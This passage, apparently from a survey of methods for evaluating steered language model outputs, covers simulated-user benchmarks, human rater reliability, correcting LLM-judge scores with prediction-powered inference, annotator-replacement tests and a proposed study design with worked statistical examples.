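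*DimSteer* (2026) is a writing tool that finds stylistic dimensions automatically and gives the user a slider for each. In a laboratory study, 16 people revised drafts with both the sliders and an ordinary chat interface. Both used the same model, so any difference in effort or sense of control would come from the interface, not the model. The researchers also asked whether the sliders offered people changes that they wanted but wouldn't have thought to request. Only the participants can answer that, because transcripts don't show unstated wishes.

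### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive. One alternative is to replace the participants with language models. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots respond to users who treat them as companions, a second language model plays the user over several turns and follows instructions to become gradually more attached. Early on, the simulated user expresses appreciation for more than the chatbot's usefulness, and by the end it treats the chatbot as one of its most important relationships. In the comparison condition, the second model is instructed not to form a bond.

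A benchmark with a scripted, simulated user can test many steering strengths in a day and show whether a model encourages an attached user or sets limits. Researchers could use it to choose which versions to try on people. But the script makes the simulated user grow more attached whatever the chatbot replies, so the benchmark can't show whether a steered model would cause a real person to become attached.

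## How reliable human ratings are and how to combine them with automated scores

Most of the studies above treat human ratings as the standard that an automated scorer has to match. But one person's rating of one text contains a lot of error, and nearly all readers make some of the same errors. Averaging several people's ratings reduces individual error but not the errors they share. Human ratings also cost too much to collect for every steered text, so researchers need a way to use ratings of a few hundred texts to correct automated scores on thousands.

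### How many readers each text needs

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the mean of k people's ratings will be if one person's ratings have reliability r:

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

It extends the earlier calculation, in which averaging ten readers divided the error variance by ten, to panels of any size.

| Reliability of one reader | 3 readers | 5 readers | 10 readers | 20 readers | Readers needed for .80 |
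|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | .14 | .21 | .34 | .51 | 76 |
| .20 | .43 | .56 | .71 | .83 | 16 |
| .33 | .60 | .71 | .83 | .91 | 9 |
| .50 | .75 | .83 | .91 | .95 | 4 |

Diallo and colleagues report slightly lower figures for ten readers in the emotion study than the formula predicts from their single-reader figures. For anger, the single-reader figure is .33, which predicts .83 for ten readers, and they report .79. For surprise, the single-reader figure is .05, which predicts .34, and they report .28. We should expect this gap because the reported figures are averages over 19 prompts. The formula's curve flattens as r rises, so prompts with poor agreement pull the average down more than prompts with good agreement raise it.

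Hiring 76 readers would be a poor way to make the surprise ratings more reliable. Reliability depends on how much the texts really differ, and steering barely changed how surprising they were. A more effective steering vector would probably raise reliability with the same panel.

The right number of readers per text also depends on the question. To estimate how angry a model sounds at a given steering strength, it's better to spread the readings over as many texts as possible. Suppose a team can pay for 1,000 readings, a single rating has a standard deviation of 1, and r is .33. If one person reads each of 1,000 texts, the standard error of the average rating is about 0.032. If ten people read each of 100 texts, it doubles to about 0.063, because extra readers reduce only the readers' error, while extra texts also average out the differences between texts.

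When a judge is checked on single texts, however, even a perfect one would correlate with one reader's ratings at only about .57 (the square root of a single reader's reliability, .33), compared with .91 for the mean of ten readers. With one reader per text, a mediocre correlation could therefore reflect either a poor judge or unreliable ratings.

### When disagreement is more than noise

The Spearman–Brown formula treats every difference between readers as error. Suppose five of ten readers rate the anger in a steered answer 0 and the other five rate it 7. The mean is 3.5, the same as if all ten had chosen 3.5. Adding readers would make that mean more precise, but it still wouldn't describe what any of them perceived.

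Having people rate some of the texts again later is an inexpensive way to find out why raters disagree. If their second scores differ from their first about as much as they differ from other people's scores, the disagreement is mostly noise. If people repeat their own scores but differ from one another, they may read the texts differently, or some may use higher numbers than others. Using higher numbers does no harm as long as the same people rate both steered and unsteered texts.

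Agreement between human raters varies widely by task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 20 datasets with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was .01 for preferences between synthetic voices, .20 for irony and for the safety of chatbot answers, .31 for persuasiveness, .60 for the quality of summaries and .88 for naming what is in a picture. Judging the tone of steered text is probably closer to judging irony or persuasiveness than to naming pictures.

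Agreement between human raters seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the raters' expertise. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports a kappa of .74 for crowdworkers who labelled sentiment in restaurant reviews, but .26 for crowdworkers who classified how two associated words are related. Experts who compared chatbot conversations reached .49. Unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators can also cause low agreement, so researchers should rule those out before concluding that a task is subjective.

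The disagreement sometimes depends on the annotators' demographic group. Omar and colleagues tested LLM judges on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, whose annotators belonged to 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four judges were acceptable substitutes for an annotator drawn from the whole pool, but only one was acceptable within every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. A team that plans to release a model steered to be "assertive" or "warm" to a broad public could check in the same way whether one group of readers finds it rude.

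### What readers miss

If a fluent, confident tone makes most people overrate an answer's accuracy, averaging the ratings of 100 readers won't remove the error. Reliability would still look excellent because the readers agree. Comparing their ratings with an LLM judge's might not reveal the problem either, since LLM judges are known to favor long or confident answers. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a judge shares with the human annotators.

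Readers also can't detect problems that don't show in the text, such as the wrong exam answers in the Auto Steer test or the sycophancy in a pleasant conversation.

Some side effects appear only across many texts. Suppose the doctor is a man in 50% of an unsteered model's stories and 60% of a steered model's. No single story would look wrong, and researchers would need about 390 stories from each model to detect the change reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). Software can easily count pronouns in all 780 stories, but a reader who sees a few dozen has almost no chance of noticing the change.

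People aren't always better than LLMs at judging tone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites research in which LLM judges outperformed crowdworkers at assessing empathy in text chats. When an LLM judge and a few hurried crowdworkers disagree about whether a steered model sounds caring, we shouldn't assume the crowdworkers are right.

Participants recruited online can also paste each text into a chatbot and copy its ratings. The study would then partly compare one language model with another, and the agreement between the judge and the supposed human readers would look better than it is. Emotion-recognition screening tests offer little protection, since a current chatbot could probably pass them. Checks for suspiciously fast answers don't catch someone who waits before submitting. It would help to have a few people rate a random subset of the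 texts in a supervised session and compare their ratings with the online ones.

The earlier estimate of £50,000 for having ten people read each of 32,000 answers assumed the emotion study's pay, which worked out at only about £6.90 an hour, so a team that pays more will need a larger budget.

Harmful text can also hurt the people who rate it, as the toxicity study by Welbl and colleagues showed. Even Diallo and colleagues, whose prompts were harmless, warned participants about possible discomfort and encouraged them to take breaks. This is another reason to ask people to read only as many texts as are needed to answer the question.

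### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a few human ratings with many automated scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for sciences such as astronomy and proteomics, where a machine-learning model can make millions of predictions but accurate measurements are scarce. For an average, it's very simple:

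$$\text{estimate} = \text{mean judge score on all texts} + \text{mean of (human − judge) on the labelled texts}$$

The judge's mean score is precise but may be biased. On the labelled texts (those with human ratings), the mean human rating minus the mean judge score measures this bias. Adding that difference to the judge's overall mean removes it.

Suppose an LLM judge reads 10,000 steered texts and calls 62% of them angry. People then label a random 200. On these, the human label (1 for angry, 0 for not angry) minus the judge's label averages −0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The estimate is 0.62 − 0.11 = 0.51. Its standard error is

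$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40^2}{200} + \frac{0.485^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.029$$

where 0.485 is the standard deviation of the judge's labels. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled texts.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | .62 | .005 | .61 to .63 |
| 200 human labels alone | about .51 | .035 | .44 to .58 |
| PPI | .51 | .029 | .45 to .57 |

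The judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but it's centered on the wrong value. In this example, the judge's labels match the readers' on about 83% of the labelled texts, with a κ of about .65, which many papers would report as good agreement. The judge labels about 14% of the texts angry when readers don't and makes the opposite error on only about 3%, so most of its errors raise the average.

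The 200 human labels become about as informative as 300, a modest improvement over using them alone. With a bad judge, plain PPI can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone would. If the judge's labels were unrelated to people's, the standard error would be about .049, and the team would do better to ignore the judge's scores.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this by giving the judge a weight. Calling the weight w, the estimate becomes

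$$w \cdot \text{mean judge score on all texts} + \text{mean of (human} - w \cdot \text{judge) on the labelled texts}$$

The estimate is the mean of the human labels when w = 0 and matches the original method when w = 1. The data determine the weight w, which is small when the judge is poor. In the example, the best weight is about 0.68, and the standard error falls to 0.026.

Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

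$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

Here n is the number of labelled texts, N is the total number of texts, and ρ is the correlation between the judge and people. In the example, ρ is about .67, so ρ² is .45 and the 200 labels give as precise an estimate as about 360 would without the judge. Having the judge score a million texts instead of 10,000 would raise this only to about 364. Once the judge has scored many more texts than people have, only a better judge or more human labels can improve the estimate.

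Arawjo recommends, based on simulations, a ρ² of at least .4, at which the human labels are as informative as roughly one and a half times as many labels without the judge, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below .2. In the role-vector study by Jeong and colleagues, ρ² was .64 for brevity and .19 for informality, so by this rule the judge would be very useful for measuring brevity but should not be used for informality. Both values are probably lower at a single steering strength, which is the case that matters here.

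Noisy human labels limit the gain too. If one reader's reliability is .33, even a perfect judge can't have a ρ² above .33 with that reader's ratings. A team that gets a low ρ² should therefore check how well people agree with one another before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

PPI works for ratings on a scale as well as for yes-or-no labels, and it doesn't need the separate true and false positive rates that the misclassification formula uses. But the labeled texts must be a random sample. If researchers label the texts that look most interesting, or stop when the result looks good, the bias they measure may not apply to the rest. PPI studies mostly assume that earlier answers don't affect the choice of what to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where they do, but for most steering studies a random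 sample is simpler.

The judge's prompt also has to be final before anyone compares the judge's scores with the human labels. Arawjo warns that even glancing at disagreements and adjusting the prompt fits the judge to those texts, so its error on them understates its error on other texts.

### Why every steering strength needs its own labels

Suppose the team also generates 10,000 unsteered texts. The judge labels 30% of them angry, and in a random sample of 200, human ratings average only 0.01 lower than the judge's. The corrected shares are 29% without steering and 51% with it.

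| | Unsteered | Steered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | .30 | .62 | .32 |
| Correction from human labels | −.01 | −.11 | −.10 |
| Corrected estimate | .29 | .51 | .22 |

Almost a third of the effect in the judge's scores was an artefact. The team would have subtracted .01 from both shares if it had labelled only unsteered texts, or .06 if it had pooled the labels, and in either case the gain would still be .32. A correction that is the same at every steering strength cancels out when researchers compare strengths, so it can't fix the difference between them, which is the number they care about most.

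Separate corrections make the result less certain. If the standard deviation of the differences is 0.30 for the unsteered texts, the gain of .22 has a standard error of about .036 and a 95% interval from .15 to .29. Labelling answers to the same prompts at every strength usually narrows the interval, because some prompts tend to produce angry answers at any strength, and this variation between prompts cancels when strengths are compared.

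Arawjo demonstrates the problem with an invented evaluation of 60 answers in two versions, one plainer and shorter than the other. The simulated judge was biased toward long answers and scored the plain version 0.08 points lower out of 25, so the change appeared to have no effect. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) with 15 human labels per version put the plain version 1.43 points ahead (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true difference of 1.5. The judge's agreement with the human scores had looked excellent (intraclass correlation 0.83) despite this bias. Steering often changes length too, so a judge with the same bias could easily hide or exaggerate its effect.

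High agreement doesn't protect against such errors. When Arawjo simulated biased judges that scored on numeric scales, tests on their raw scores gave the most false positives at agreement levels that researchers usually call "almost perfect". For rating scales, false positives peaked at agreement of around .80 to .90. With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but at a κ of .81 about 37% of tests still found an effect that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%.

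A biased judge can produce more false positives when it agrees more closely with people, because its scores contain less noise to obscure the bias. With enough texts, even a small bias becomes statistically significant. Arawjo's unbiased judges produced false positives at about the normal rate however well they agreed with people, so agreement itself isn't the cause. The results depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so we can't use them to estimate how many published steering results are wrong. But they do show that a high κ doesn't justify the common practice of testing a judge's scores as if people had given them.

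Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, and the accompanying software does not calculate a corrected result with fewer than 15. Under this recommendation, a study with five steering strengths needs at least 150 labelled texts. If the standard deviation of the differences is 0.40 again, 30 labels give a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to detect a large bias but too large to compare two similar strengths.

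### Testing whether a judge can replace a reader

Researchers who want to replace human annotators with a judge, rather than correct the judge, can use the alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues. It gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the judge represents the group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. The test requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts.

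The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining annotators. Suppose three people rate the anger in a text at 5, 4 and 1, and the judge gives it 4. If we leave out the person who chose 1, the judge wins on this text because its score is much closer to the remaining ratings of 5 and 4. If we leave out the person who chose 4, the judge ties with that person, and the tie counts in favour of both.

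This gives the share of texts on which the judge was at least as close as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator was at least as close as the judge. The judge beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of .10 for crowdworkers, .15 for skilled annotators and .20 for experts. For example, if an expert's share is .75, the judge's must be significantly above .55. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for testing several of them.

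On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed with some style of prompt. But the results varied a lot within datasets. On a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, every LLM passed for sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten qualities, often ones that require emotional or contextual understanding. A steering team should therefore run the test separately for each attribute it plans to score.

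The test works best when the same people label every text, which steering studies often can't arrange. In the emotion study, each group of ten people read texts for only one prompt. AltRA-Test, the successor by Omar and colleagues, doesn't require this. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per text, replaces one with the judge's and calculates how much the agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, allowing for chance. If agreement among the humans is .40, disagreement is .60 and may rise to .66, so agreement with the judge included may fall to .34.

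With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 if each judge used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets, and no judge passed on persuasiveness. About 100 texts were often enough for the test. One dataset of pictures had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test was right. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence for the test, though correct labels are much easier to define for pictures than for tone.

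Passing the test is weaker evidence that a judge is good when the human annotators barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below .1, so Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least .2. A useless judge might pass on surprise in the emotion study, where single-reader reliability was .05. Calderon and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately recruit weak annotators to make a judge look good, and they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and to publish their labels.

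A judge that passes is also only about as good as one annotator. If one annotator's ratings have a reliability of .33, a judge can pass and still be much less reliable than a panel of ten.

Calderon and colleagues write that once a judge passes the replacement test, researchers can "confidently rely" on its annotations. Arawjo considers a correction mandatory however good the agreement is. For steering, Arawjo's position seems safer, because a judge could pass the test on a mixture of steered and unsteered texts and still be biased at one steering strength, which would distort the comparison. Replacement tests are more useful for tasks that don't use the scores to compare conditions, such as sorting a large collection of texts by tone.

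### A workable study design

Separate papers already contain much of what a good study needs. Gao and colleagues had people rate answers from every combination of model, behaviour and steering setting. Zeng and colleagues used side-by-side pairs, and Jeong and colleagues compared their steered model with both an unsteered model and a prompted one. The comparison with the prompted model matters because it tests whether steering works better than simply asking for the desired style.

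To evaluate a vector for anger, a team could write 1,000 prompts and generate five answers to each: one unsteered, one with an instruction to sound angry, and one at each of three steering strengths. The strongest setting should go slightly past the point where the text starts to deteriorate, so that the team can locate that point. The team should use other texts beforehand to choose the strengths and finalise the judge's prompt.

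People then read the answers to a random 60 of these prompts. They see two answers at a time, in random order and without labels. Each steered answer is paired once with the unsteered answer and once with the prompted one, which makes six pairs per prompt and 360 in total. Three readers compare each pair, for a total of 1,080 comparisons. If each person reads 24 pairs, about the reading load of the emotion study, this takes 45 people. It costs around £340 at that study's £7.50 per person, or less than £700 at double the pay.

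Each reader should get pairs from many different prompts. Participants in the emotion study saw only one prompt each and probably soon guessed what the researchers were varying. Repeating two pairs per reader with the order reversed would show how consistent each reader's judgments are.

The form should start with an open question, such as "Does anything stand out about either text?", before any scale suggests what to look for. Readers then say which text shows more anger and by how much, and do the same for sadness, disgust, fear and joy. Coherence and relevance to the request need separate questions, because readers given only an "overall quality" scale may lower the score for an unpleasant topic. Comparisons don't show how angry either text is, so readers should also rate the anger in each one from 0 to 7. Someone who doesn't know which text is which can sort the comments into themes and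 count how often each theme appears at each steering strength.

The LLM judge answers the same scale questions for all 6,000 pairs, and PPI corrects its results separately for each type of pair. If ρ² is .4, the 60 labelled prompts give about as much precision as 96 would without the judge. The share of pairs in which people find the steered text angrier would then have a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a strong effect from a weak one. Comparing steering with prompting may need more labels, since the two could be close, and halving the margin takes about four times as many. Tests of factual accuracy, sycophancy and refusals should run alongside the ratings on far more texts, because readers can't be expected to notice when steering makes these worse.

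The team should publish one row for every rating, with the text, the prompt, the condition, an anonymous reader ID, the reader's scores and comment, and the judge's score. It should also record the exact version of the judge and the sampling method. Other researchers can then calculate agreement on single texts within each steering strength, rescore all the texts with a newer judge, and look for readers who consistently differ from the rest. Omar and colleagues note that many existing datasets don't identify annotators even by number, which makes it impossible to tell such readers from random noise.
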